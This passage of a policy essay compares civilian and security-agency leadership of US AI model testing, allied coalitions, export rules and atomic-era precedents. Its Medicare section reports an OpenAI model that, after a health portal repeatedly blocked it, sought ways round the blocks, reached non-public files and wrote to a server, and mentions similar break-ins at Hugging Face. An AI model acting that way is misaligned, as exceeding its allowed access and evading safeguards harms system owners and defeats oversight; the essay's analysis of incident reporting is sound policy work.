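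A security agency can also have access to models without leading the partnership. Himes wanted the spy agencies to see models early and the Commerce Department to have a role too. If a civilian body ran the testing and the NSA took part, the partnership would have the intelligence and secure buildings that supporters of a security lead want, provided that the NSA shared what it knew. Those supporters can fairly reply that agencies rarely share their best secrets with a body they do not control. The TRAINS task force gave the American government a chance to find out whether they would, but its published record lists members and plans, with little about what the members told each other.

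### The NSA's other interests

The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that can find unknown flaws in software helps with both. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the agency has used a version of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

If a test reveals a new way to break into widely used software, defenders want the flaw fixed everywhere, but a security agency may want to keep it secret. A civilian institute would be less tempted to do so. The NSA has faced this conflict over ordinary software flaws for many years, and the US government has a standing process in which several agencies decide what to disclose. The NSA deserves some credit in the encryption case because it issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. But the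 matter had been secret for months, and outsiders cannot tell what the agency did with the knowledge during that time.

The NSA also has a conflict over contracts, because it belongs to the Defense Department, which has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since early 2026. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop some of its limits on military use. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. A company in this position might reasonably worry about showing its unreleased models to another part of the same department.

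In practice the relationship survived, and the NSA obtained exceptions and continued to use Mythos. The civilian Commerce Department, however, imposed export controls that temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. Companies can fall out with any arm of the government, and the evidence that they trust civilian agencies more is weaker than supporters of a civilian lead tend to assume.

### The case for a civilian agency

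A stronger argument for civilian leadership is that AI defence covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, nuclear secrets and loss of control, and no single security agency knows all of these fields. TRAINS, for example, drew its disease experts from the National Institutes of Health, and many of its nuclear weapons experts would have come from the Energy Department's laboratories. Countermeasures involve even more of civilian life, including hospitals, water companies and vaccine makers. An agency that specialises in one threat will tend to see that one best. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, an NSA-centred process ended up reviewing only cyber capabilities.

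Allies and the companies' multinational staff may also accept a civilian lead more readily, though this rests more on common sense than on evidence.

A civilian institute can usually tell the public more about its work, and outsiders can check it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with government drug approval and vehicle safety checks. In those fields, agencies publish their criteria, take comments and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Under the order, an intelligence agency makes the most important judgements almost entirely in secret.

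The comparison is a little unfair to the NSA. Publishing a car safety standard does not help anyone cause a crash, but an enemy could learn which hacking methods work from a detailed test of hacking skill, and a developer could use the test to train a model to pass it. So some of the tests have to stay secret, whoever runs them.

### How much has to be secret?

A government can keep its tests secret and still publish its rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, and points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the US government published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds at which controls applied, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore work out what the law required of them.

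De Mooy argues that an AI developer should likewise be able to predict, before it finishes training, whether its model will face review. The obvious public measure is the amount of computation used in training. Earlier American rules and proposals set a threshold of 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Developers can measure this in advance, but it is a poor guide to danger, because better methods achieve the same ability with less computation and further training can make a model more capable without crossing the threshold. De Mooy therefore treats a computation threshold as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities.

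The rest of the proposal concerns fair procedure:

- The review would have a maximum length, and the company could release the model when time ran out unless the government invoked a specific legal power.
- The government would publish how it chooses the organisations that get early access. About 100 had it by August 2026, with no public criteria.
- A developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority.
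- The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

None of this would reveal how to attack a network. It wouldn't require a civilian lead either, because the NSA could publish the same figures. The agency does publish when it wants to. In September 2026, the NSA and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale by training their own models on the American models' answers. But it is easier for a security agency to warn about foreign rivals than to issue a critical report on a company whose models it uses.

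Civilian status does not guarantee openness either. If the reports about June are right, a few White House officials could silence CAISI without moving it out of the Commerce Department. Republican senator Ted Budd objected on practical grounds. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that CAISI's public findings help researchers and warn businesses away from insecure Chinese models. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the two bodies work together and to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

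Budd's point applies to defence as a whole. Most of the people who repair a hospital's computers or a power company's network have no security clearance. They could act on the warning in AISI's published Zero Energy results, but a classified version would have been useless to them. Keeping results from attackers also keeps them from most defenders, so a partnership should probably publish the general finding by default and hold back the method. A legal duty to report would protect that default better than a change of department.

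### What the intermediary has to do

Whether a civilian or a security agency leads, an institution or group of institutions has to link the government and the companies. Zelikow and colleagues call this the intermediary. It has to work inside the companies to understand models that are still in development, and outside them to use classified information and study threats that the companies would never look at. Its findings guide the work on countermeasures and preparedness.

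The intermediary does not have to repeat every test that a company has run, which the paper says would waste money. But companies "should not grade their own homework", so the intermediary must be able to check the quality of their tests, reach its own conclusion and explain it in terms that worried citizens and their representatives can understand. It must also keep each company's secrets from the others, because companies would soon leave a partnership that leaked their methods to competitors.

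A civilian institute would find it difficult to handle secrets, but it can borrow cleared staff and secure computers from other agencies. A security agency would find it difficult to explain its work believably, and it is less obvious what it could borrow to fix that, though outside assessors might help.

Zelikow and colleagues insist that the intermediary should not regulate the industry, mostly for reasons to do with the coalition. Regulation is a national responsibility, and an intermediary that worked in several countries would have to deal with several sets of regulators, each with its own interests, stakeholders and democratic procedures. The intermediary should give these regulators relevant information but keep them at arm's length. It should also leave democratic governments to weigh risks against benefits, informed by its evaluations.

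A simpler reason, which the essay leaves mostly unstated, is that an engineer will more readily tell a visiting expert about a worrying result if the expert cannot use it to block the product. Partly for this reason, many countries keep crash investigators separate from the people who license airlines.

One objection is that developers may ignore an evaluator without power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to a plan that would require every frontier developer to submit its models to CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline for finishing its evaluation. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every new frontier model.

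Zelikow and colleagues find a partial answer in liability law. When courts decide whether a product was unreasonably dangerous, they often rely on expert analyses and industry standards, even non-binding ones. If an institute found that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its uses, a company that released it anyway could face ruinous lawsuits. The institute could therefore influence companies without giving them orders. But this works only if courts can see the findings. A victim's lawyer can't use a secret review, so the secrecy of the August framework removes the main way an evaluator without formal power could be effective.

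Neither American body fits the description well. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models after scrutiny the public knew little about, "like a secret regulatory regime". If this is accurate, the evaluator is close to being the regulator. CAISI's official duties include defending American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring US dominance of international standards, so a foreign government could reasonably doubt that it is neutral. AISI fits better because it tests models and advises the government but leaves the decisions to others.

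### Proposals for a mixed design

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the NSA's lead but proposes a check on it. It argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody with technical knowledge can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, non-profit organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cyber security.

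These centres would act as third-party assessors, and federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The US government already buys cloud computing in a similar way, with independent assessors checking a service before officials authorise it. The proposal would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, so a water company or a bank could see whether it qualified.

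The centres would be independent of the AI companies, because their contracts restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers for funding. Their independence from the NSA is more doubtful, because the Defense Department would choose them and provides much of their work. They could find a technical error, but may hesitate to tell their main customer that the whole standard is wrong. An extra step would also use up part of a review that lasts at most 30 days.

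| Design | Who tests the models | Who has the final say | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, in classified tests | The NSA's director on which models count as covered | Nobody outside can check the result |
| Federation of American Scientists | Research centres under government contract | Federal agencies with security clearance | The centres depend on the Defense Department |
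| Plan reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology | CAISI | The company, once CAISI finishes or the deadline passes | It is only as strong as CAISI's staff and equipment |
| Britain's AISI | A civilian institute with help from the security services | The company | The institute cannot act on what it finds |

The plan that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed also assumes a new industry of private assessors. The institute doubts it is needed, because with only about five frontier companies to cover, a government body could be faster and more independent.

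Dividing the work by threat would avoid some of these problems. The NSA would run the classified cyber tests, where its advantage is greatest, and health and energy agencies would do the same in their own fields. A civilian institute would set the common rules, deal with the companies and publish what it safely could. This is close to what the October 2024 memorandum set up, and much of it still exists in TRAINS and in CAISI's agreements with the companies.

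The NSA might want to keep a dangerous finding secret when the civilian institute wants to warn hospitals about it. If the task force had a civilian chair but no rule for settling such disputes, the White House would decide, and the security agencies have been winning the argument there since June 2026. A civilian lead would have real authority only if the institute could publish its general finding unless a named official overruled it in writing, and if Congress were told of each override.

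## Should one country act alone or with its allies?

A government that acts alone in AI defence shares its secrets with fewer people and can decide faster, but it has only its own testers and intelligence. The United States can seriously consider acting alone because most of the leading AI companies fall under its jurisdiction, while its allies mostly can't. An Australian or French institute may have excellent testers, but it cannot make a company in San Francisco give them access to a model. The United States therefore has most of the say over whether a coalition exists, and advocates of one have to give it a reason to share.

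### The three circles

Zelikow and colleagues propose different groups of countries for different kinds of work, which they describe as circles of increasing size.

The small circle would be the coalition for AI defence itself. Its members would study the worst uses of frontier AI and develop countermeasures, so they would handle secret intelligence and models deliberately made harmful. The essay calls for a coalition of the "ready, willing, and able", so a country could not join just by agreeing with the aims.

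A larger circle would consist of the countries that make AI hardware. A few of them control choke points in the supply chain, so they could form an "AI Compute Suppliers' Group" and set common conditions for buyers. One version borrows from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up military uses. The leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe AI with states that accepted safeguards on their own AI work, and export controls on hardware might enforce the bargain. The four authors think this is worth considering but take no position on it, because governments have not yet worked out their relationship with the companies that control the technology.

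The widest group of countries would cooperate on science. The main institution for this, an international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, already existed in 2024 and produced a report on the safety of advanced AI. Thirty countries took part, and China was welcome. The panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists agree on the evidence before political leaders discuss it.

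This arrangement is useful mainly for dealing with China. In 2024 governments were arguing about whether to include China in the cooperation between AI safety institutes, because some of the research was sensitive. If the allies do the sensitive work separately, they can keep China out of it and still discuss common safety problems with Chinese scientists. Zelikow and colleagues would even welcome China into the suppliers' group if China set up its own institute. They point out that allies who cooperate on nuclear weapons also belong to the much broader Nuclear Suppliers Group.

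They don't think a universal agreement could replace the small group. They find the record of inclusive controls discouraging, particularly for biological weapons. Arms control has worked when rivals understood each other's strategic needs and agreed that inspection was practical. In 2024 governments had not seriously assessed what an enemy could do with advanced AI, so their negotiators would hardly have known what to ask for.

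### Why start with the American and British institutes?

Zelikow and colleagues would form the small circle from the American and British institutes, partly because the two were already working together. They also cite the character of the companies, their workforces and where the key scientists live. Those reasons support including Britain, since Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

The four authors would not automatically admit members of the Five Eyes, the obvious alternative, because the alliance was formed to collect signals intelligence, which shows little about who can test an AI model. Automatic membership would put New Zealand ahead of Japan, which has an AI institute and an important part of the chip supply chain. Canada or Australia could still join on the strength of what they would contribute.

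The essay does not explain how a government would prove that it was "able". A sensible test would be whether the new member would let the coalition do something it could not do before. An ally might bring skilled testers, knowledge of a particular foreign weapons programme, or secure computers. AISI has passed this test for Britain by building a cyber range that American companies wanted to try their models on. An ally that only wanted to read the results would increase the risk of leaks and contribute little to the work, so regular briefings might suit it better.

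### A project to build frontier AI

The most detailed argument for including allies comes from Belfield (2024), who proposed that the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies jointly build huge computing clusters and train frontier models on them, possibly all the way to AGI. Private and national projects could eventually join if a pilot went well. Zelikow and colleagues want a different kind of project, a coalition that stops at "base camp", where it can evaluate dangers and prepare countermeasures. Some of Belfield's reasons for including allies apply to both projects, but others depend on the enormous cost of building.

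The clearest advantage of acting with allies is that they could share the expense of training frontier AI and the debt used to finance it. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run cost between $10 million and $100 million in 2024, and that the computing cluster for it typically cost about ten times as much. If past trends held, a run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade.

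A defensive project costs much less because companies have already paid to develop the models. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that the British Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A medium-sized country can afford that alone. Pooling resources would still avoid some duplication, and it would matter more if evaluators began to train hostile models from scratch. But the United States does not need its allies' money to test models its own companies have built.

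Belfield's next reason for working with allies is access to resources. Building frontier AI requires machines from the Netherlands, chips from Taiwan, parts from Japan and South Korea, and plenty of electricity, which Canada, France and Scandinavia can supply cheaply. These needs give allies some leverage. If Washington shut them out, they could try to build it without the United States, and Belfield notes that the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. He regards this kind of project as very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China.

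In a defensive project, chips and energy are mostly the companies' responsibility, and talent matters more. Belfield says that Britain and Canada can contribute AI researchers and a trusted intelligence relationship. Few people can design a realistic attack on a company network or judge a model's advice on growing a virus, and some of them work for allied governments. Access to them is probably the best selfish reason for Washington to cooperate with allies on AI defence.

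#### Restraint and reassurance

Belfield also expects a joint project to behave better than a national one. The parliaments and publics of several countries would debate it. Allies and investors would want to know what they were paying for, and officials would have to justify their decisions with evidence. If the US government tried to use the project against its own citizens or to take a reckless risk, its partners could object and then leave.

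That argument applies well to AI defence, because it involves work that is easy to turn to other purposes. A team that has trained a model to design pathogens, for example, has made something close to a weapon. Allied testers could see whether defensive work was turning into something else, but they could restrain it only if they saw all of it. Belfield thinks Washington would most likely make the final decisions, with allies having a right to be notified or consulted. The allies' main sanction would be to withdraw, and losing some British testers would hurt the US government much less than losing Dutch and Taiwanese chip technology.

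Reassuring adversaries is a weaker reason to work with allies when the project is defensive. China might fear that an American president would secretly order a surprise attack using advanced AI. Belfield argues that an allied project would reduce this fear, since it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join such a plot secretly. The partners would also need to tell each other when a training run would start, how long it would last and what data it would use. They could give Beijing a redacted version of some of this information.

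A project that only tests models gives China less to fear. The exception is research on biological weapons, where defensive work can look much like offensive work from outside. Including British or Canadian scientists might reassure China a little, but a suspicious government could just as easily conclude that the allies were developing weapons together.

#### Joint decisions and espionage

Belfield weighs these benefits against two drawbacks. Allies who share decisions can block each other or outvote the United States, though the voting rules could take many forms. Each new member also gives foreign spies more people to recruit and more buildings to enter. The atomic spies of the 1940s remain the standard example of this danger.

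Decisions are easier in a defensive coalition because its members don't need to agree on much. The American and British institutes, for example, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet without having to vote on whether it was safe. Allies would disagree more seriously about whether to create a particularly dangerous model or publish a finding that one of them wanted to keep secret.

Espionage is the more difficult problem. Belfield would put the clusters in the United States and have its security agencies guard them. He notes that allies have already satisfied the US government about their security in NATO and the Five Eyes. A defensive coalition could host its most harmful models the same way. Visiting allies would work on a machine in one guarded building, so nobody would have to send the weights abroad, but the visitors would still take home what they learned.

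### Belfield's ranking

Belfield compares three ways to develop advanced AI on seven criteria. In the table, 1 is the best rank and 3 the worst.

| Criterion | Meaning | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People can accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves cannot steal the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys the system before rigorous tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |
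| Non-adversarial | The project does not set off a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | The project does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those in charge do not turn the AI against others' rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are Belfield's own judgement. He gives reasons for them but measured nothing, and he writes that the field has no consensus on the question. The allied project's five first places don't add up to a score, because two of them partly overlap. A project that sets off a race is also more likely to provoke a war. The ranks also don't show the size of each gap, and the last row could outweigh all the others if allied governments could never agree to build the project.

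*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) provides a partial check on Belfield's ranking. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They rate the risks of an American national project as high for war, loss of control and locking in a bad regime, but low for misuse. Belfield ranks a national project worst on misuse, but uses the word differently. Barnett and Scher mainly mean misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors, whom a closely guarded project would keep out. Belfield means abuse by the people who run the project, which Barnett and Scher would largely count as locking in a bad regime. Both works therefore treat a national project as relatively good at keeping AI from outsiders, but dangerous because its own government could abuse it.

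Barnett and Scher do not rate an allied project, and the national project they describe is unusually aggressive, seeking control over AI development worldwide. Their ratings support Belfield's worries about acting alone more than his hopes for an alliance.

Some of the rankings would change for a purely defensive project. Allied work would look more feasible, because American and British testers have already worked together. A national project would probably remain the most secure. It would also be much less likely to start a race, since it would test models that companies were building anyway. The gap between the national and allied designs is therefore smaller in AI defence, and the case for allies has to rest more on their skills, their intelligence and their ability to notice abuse.

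### What the law lets a foreigner see

Even when governments want to cooperate, their laws may stop the people who would do the work. Suppose an American company agrees to build a harmful biology model for the coalition to study. One of its best engineers is an Indian citizen who lives in California on a work visa. The rules would affect her in this order:

1. **The company classifies the knowledge.** The State Department's arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, cover technical data about items on an official list of military goods. The Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses. Published research usually falls outside both sets of rules, but a model that somebody has designed to help make weapons may not.
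2. **The company checks her status.** American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under these rules. Someone on a work visa does.
3. **The law treats sharing as exporting.** If a colleague shows her controlled technical data in the California office, the company has legally exported that data to India. No file has to leave the building.
4. **The company looks for an exemption or applies for a licence.** Under the Commerce rules, the answer depends on the technology and on her nationality. The arms rules usually require permission whatever country she comes from.
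5. **Secret material requires a security clearance.** The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. A colleague with permanent residence would have had no trouble with the export rules but would probably have to stop here.

A company can't easily avoid all this by staffing the project with Americans. Belfield points out that US law forbids employers to discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. Many government facilities require citizenship, and some expect staff to have been born in the country or to have no close friends or relatives in hostile states. Vetting may cover a person's finances, sex life and drug use. Staff work in windowless rooms without their phones, and may need approval before attending a conference abroad. Belfield expects such conditions to hurt recruitment and slow research.

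Zelikow and colleagues mention another option, in which a company sets up a subsidiary for national security work. They warn that this would be expensive and could fragment the company's management. It could also separate the project from the foreign engineers who understand the model best.

An evaluator from AISI would face different obstacles, because giving him controlled technical data counts as an export to Britain. In September 2024, as part of the AUKUS security pact with Britain and Australia, the State Department dropped the licence requirement for much of the defence trade with both countries. But the exemption excludes a list of sensitive technologies, and organisations need approval before they can use it.

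The evaluator also needs a clearance. The British government would vet him, and American officials can accept the result without repeating the investigation. They would still have to decide whether Britain may have the particular information, because a clearance does not entitle him to see everything. If he then wants to discuss an alarming finding with Canada's institute, he generally needs American permission to share any American technical data or secrets it contains. Every new country in a coalition therefore adds another set of permissions.

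Governments can remove much of this friction when they want to, as they did with the AUKUS exemption. Washington could write a similar exemption for named AI institutes. Evaluators can also share a conclusion without revealing the secret information behind it. But permission that depends on an official's decision can be lost just as quickly, as Anthropic's foreign users found when the company withdrew its most advanced models in June 2026. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, describes "a major panic" afterwards among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their own governments to act.

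The Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) found that more countries were seeking alternatives to foreign AI, even when these did not match the best models. If the United States acts alone, fewer allies might therefore depend on its companies, and it might have less influence over the models used by those that switch.

### Allied cooperation in late 2026

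Zelikow and colleagues hoped to build on a memorandum of understanding that the American and British governments signed for their new institutes in April 2024. Such a memorandum sets out what two governments intend to do, but neither can enforce it in court.

The two institutes were still working together in July 2026, on the Chinese model Kimi K3. Their partnership also survived the White House's short-lived request in September to keep new American models from AISI, but Britain had learned that its access to those models depended on decisions in Washington that could change quickly. Joint work is easier on a Chinese model with public weights, because no American official has to agree to share it.

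The wider network of institutes, which ten countries and the European Union agreed to form at a summit in Seoul in 2024, is looser. Belfield lists the members as the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. The network belongs outside the small circle. Its members can compare methods and work towards common standards, but membership does not entitle Singapore or Italy to see an unreleased American model. Some pairs of members have formed closer relationships, such as Britain and Canada, which renewed their partnership in October 2026.

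#### The Manchester Compact

Britain has meanwhile turned to a much larger group. It holds the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies that includes China and Russia, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that he wanted its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out four aims, which it called guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
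- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The British government decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, although Parliament had been pressing for stronger rules at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). AISI was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

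The Compact cannot replace a defensive coalition, because nobody would discuss the results of a secret weapons test in front of China and Russia, which are among the states whose use of AI the small circle would study. The Compact is more like the widest circle, though it asks for political commitments, while the scientific panel asks only for evidence. Its promise of quick incident reports could be valuable even among rivals, because a model that escapes control may end up on anyone's computers.

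Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Agreement will be difficult because their companies build most of the leading models, so these two governments have the most to lose from outside checks. Britain's strongest asset in the talks may be AISI, because countries that want help with testing have few other places to ask. But Britain can teach its methods more freely than it can share access to American models, which it does not control.

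### The Medicare breach

Australia's experience in 2026 shows that a close ally of the United States can still be outside the relationship that matters for AI defence. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes and AUKUS, and it has an AI safety institute. On 18 June, an OpenAI research team used an internal model to gather information online about public spending on medicines. A statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked the model. The model looked for ways around the blocks, reached non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.

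The timeline below draws on the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), and a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence agency.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The OpenAI model gets into the Medicare portal |
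| 24 July | The Australian Signals Directorate warns about AI agents after OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, an AI company |
| 10 September | OpenAI reports the Medicare breach in an email to a public mailbox |
| 15 September | The agency that runs the portal tells the Signals Directorate |
| About 18 September | The responsible minister hears of it |
| 19–20 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese hears of it |
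| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

The damage was small. The portal held statistics on health spending, and investigators had found no sign that the model reached personal records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data was "not particularly sensitive" and had not been behind "a particularly high fence". OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

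The delay was much more worrying, because for twelve weeks the Australian government did not know that a model from OpenAI, an American company, had broken into one of its portals. In July its signals agency warned the public about a similar break-in at Hugging Face, apparently unaware that the portal had already been breached. Even after the email arrived, officials were not confident they knew what the model had done until OpenAI explained it.

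Australia had no working relationship with OpenAI. AISI tests OpenAI's unreleased models, so its staff and OpenAI's engineers know each other and can discuss strange behaviour before it becomes a diplomatic incident. Australia had to wait for a message in a mailbox that anyone could write to. Its intelligence alliances did not help because they connect governments, and OpenAI had the information.

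A place in the small circle might not have been enough, however, because OpenAI was using the model for its own research, which an agreement to test models before release would not necessarily cover. Membership also would not have made the Australian government act faster on the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays within the government, and Albanese's inquiry was also to examine why Australian agencies had not detected the intrusion themselves. Access to frontier models does not make a country's own networks secure. In late November Burnham ordered an investigation into an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI tools had made possible.

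Australia responded with plans for legislation. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also planned a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review by Albanese's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, covers both reporting duties and strategic cooperation with AI firms.

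Australia can use a reporting law to punish a company that does business there and keeps quiet, but the law can't give officials the experience with frontier models they would need to understand a report. To get that experience, they would need regular contact with the companies or with an institute that already has such contact. Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise could provide some of that contact.

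The American and British institutes could also agree with the companies on a rule for warning allies. When a model breaks into a system in an allied country, the company would tell a named official there within a day or two. Australia would not have to join any secret tests, and nobody would have to send model weights abroad. Officials could usually describe a break-in to its victim without revealing how the model works. The United States would give up very little by supporting such a rule, and it would get the same warning if an ally's model broke into an American system.

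## What does the history of the atomic bomb show?

The United States has already tried several of these arrangements with another dangerous technology, the atomic bomb. During the Second World War, the army led the programme, large companies did much of the work, and Britain and Canada took part. After the war, the United States gave the programme to a civilian commission and stopped sharing most of it with Britain. It began sharing again in the 1950s, with the same commission in charge. This history is therefore a good test of whether civilian leadership leads to a coalition. It also shows the terms on which companies agreed to do secret work for a government.

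### An army project built by companies

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, grew out of university research. In June 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the work on plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel a bomb, and in September General Leslie Groves took over the whole project. The army had extraordinary powers. According to Belfield, the government kept much of the money in a trust account hidden from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. It also gave Groves top priority for scarce materials.

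The army still needed a company that could turn a laboratory experiment into a factory. Groves chose DuPont, a maker of explosives and chemicals that had long designed and built its own plants. According to *DuPont Company*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI, he told DuPont's executives that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. DuPont's engineers spent a few days reviewing the research in Chicago and thought that regular production was possible in 1945, but only if every favourable assumption held.

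Their caution was reasonable. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, which the government and DuPont drew up nine months into the work, describes a plant meant to produce about a pound of plutonium a day. By then scientists had made about four millionths of a pound. DuPont could not learn much from the pilot plant because it had to design the full plant while still building the pilot. If the cooling water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, a reactor could explode and spread a cloud of radioactive smoke.

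DuPont suggested that the government first compare plutonium with two other routes to a bomb, and lent three of the five members of the committee that did so. The government then asked again. DuPont repeated that it had no experience in the field, the government insisted, and the company signed a preliminary contract in December 1942. The main terms were these:

- The government paid all the costs and a fixed fee of one dollar.
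- The government received all the patents.
- The government covered any losses or liabilities.
- DuPont had complete control of design, construction and operation, with the Chicago scientists in a subordinate role.

DuPont itself insisted on the nominal one-dollar fee. After the First World War, critics had called it and other arms makers "merchants of death", and its leaders did not want to be accused of profiteering again. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont waited years for the dollar because the government took so long to close the contract.

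But DuPont received more than its fee. It bore almost none of the financial risk that the plant might fail or poison the surrounding country. According to an insider's account quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, the government also set up a fund for injury claims and put DuPont in control of it, so that money would still be there if radiation made workers ill many years later. Decades afterwards, DuPont was still defending itself in court over Hanford's long-term effects. This kind of protection could matter more than the price of the contract to a company asked to build a deliberately harmful AI model.

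Hanford, in Washington State, became the largest single construction project of the war. DuPont had promised to leave after the war, and it left in 1946 although the Secretary of War pleaded with it to stay. General Electric took over. In 1950 the government asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. The company again asked for full responsibility, and also for a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the work. It ran the plant until 1989.

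### A weapons laboratory run by a telephone company

Hanford was a government-owned, company-operated plant. Under this arrangement, the government buys the site, pays for the buildings and owns what the plant produces. A company supplies managers and technical knowledge under a contract, and usually employs the staff. The government decides what the plant is for, covers the costs and may also pay the company a fee. If the company leaves, the government can bring in another one and keep the plant and most of the workforce.

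AT&T, the national telephone company, managed the Sandia weapons laboratory in New Mexico from 1949 to 1993, probably the longest that a single company has run an American weapons laboratory. Sandia began in 1945 as a branch of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Its staff assembled bombs and made parts for them. When officials of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) inspected the weapons sites, they found that the stockpile they had expected did not exist. The existing bomb was closer to a laboratory device than to something soldiers could use, and the AEC wanted factory managers to redesign it.

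The University of California, which ran Los Alamos, wanted to give up Sandia because its regents thought a university should not make weapons in peacetime. According to *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), the AEC chose AT&T because the company combined a research arm, Bell Telephone Laboratories, with a manufacturing arm, Western Electric. In May 1949 Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, offering the company a chance to perform "an exceptional service in the national interest" (Truman 1949).

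Wilson's main worry was a lawsuit the Justice Department had filed four months earlier to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T. Now another part of the government wanted to hire AT&T because the two were part of the same company. Wilson asked for assurance that nobody would use the Sandia contract against the company in court. He also insisted on taking no profit or fee, and wanted the record to show that the government had approached AT&T.

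Justice Department officials said they had no antitrust objection to the contract. After a conversation with AEC chairman David Lilienthal, Wilson noted that Lilienthal had hinted the department would not press its suit. The hint turned out to be wrong, and the case ended in 1956 with a settlement that restricted AT&T's business but let it keep Western Electric.

In a history that Sandia published while AT&T was still running the lab, Furman concludes that AT&T had little to gain from Sandia except the government's goodwill. Furman also reports that the Defense Department became AT&T's ally in later antitrust fights. Such goodwill is valuable to a company whose structure is under attack, so a company that refuses a fee can still have a strong interest in the relationship.

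AT&T's people also advised the government before it made its decision. Mervin Kelly, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, conducted the study that supported bringing in industrial management, and the president of Bell Laboratories sat on the AEC's main advisory committee. AT&T does not seem to have schemed for the job, and few people outside such companies could have given useful advice. But the AEC had no equally expert adviser without a stake in the outcome. AI evaluators have much the same problem when most of the experts work for the companies being evaluated.

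Western Electric set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, which took over the laboratory on 1 November 1949 with about 1,700 employees. Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab* (2019) records that Martin Marietta replaced AT&T in 1993 and a Honeywell company took over in 2017. By 2019 the laboratory employed nearly 13,000 people and could change operators without losing its knowledge.

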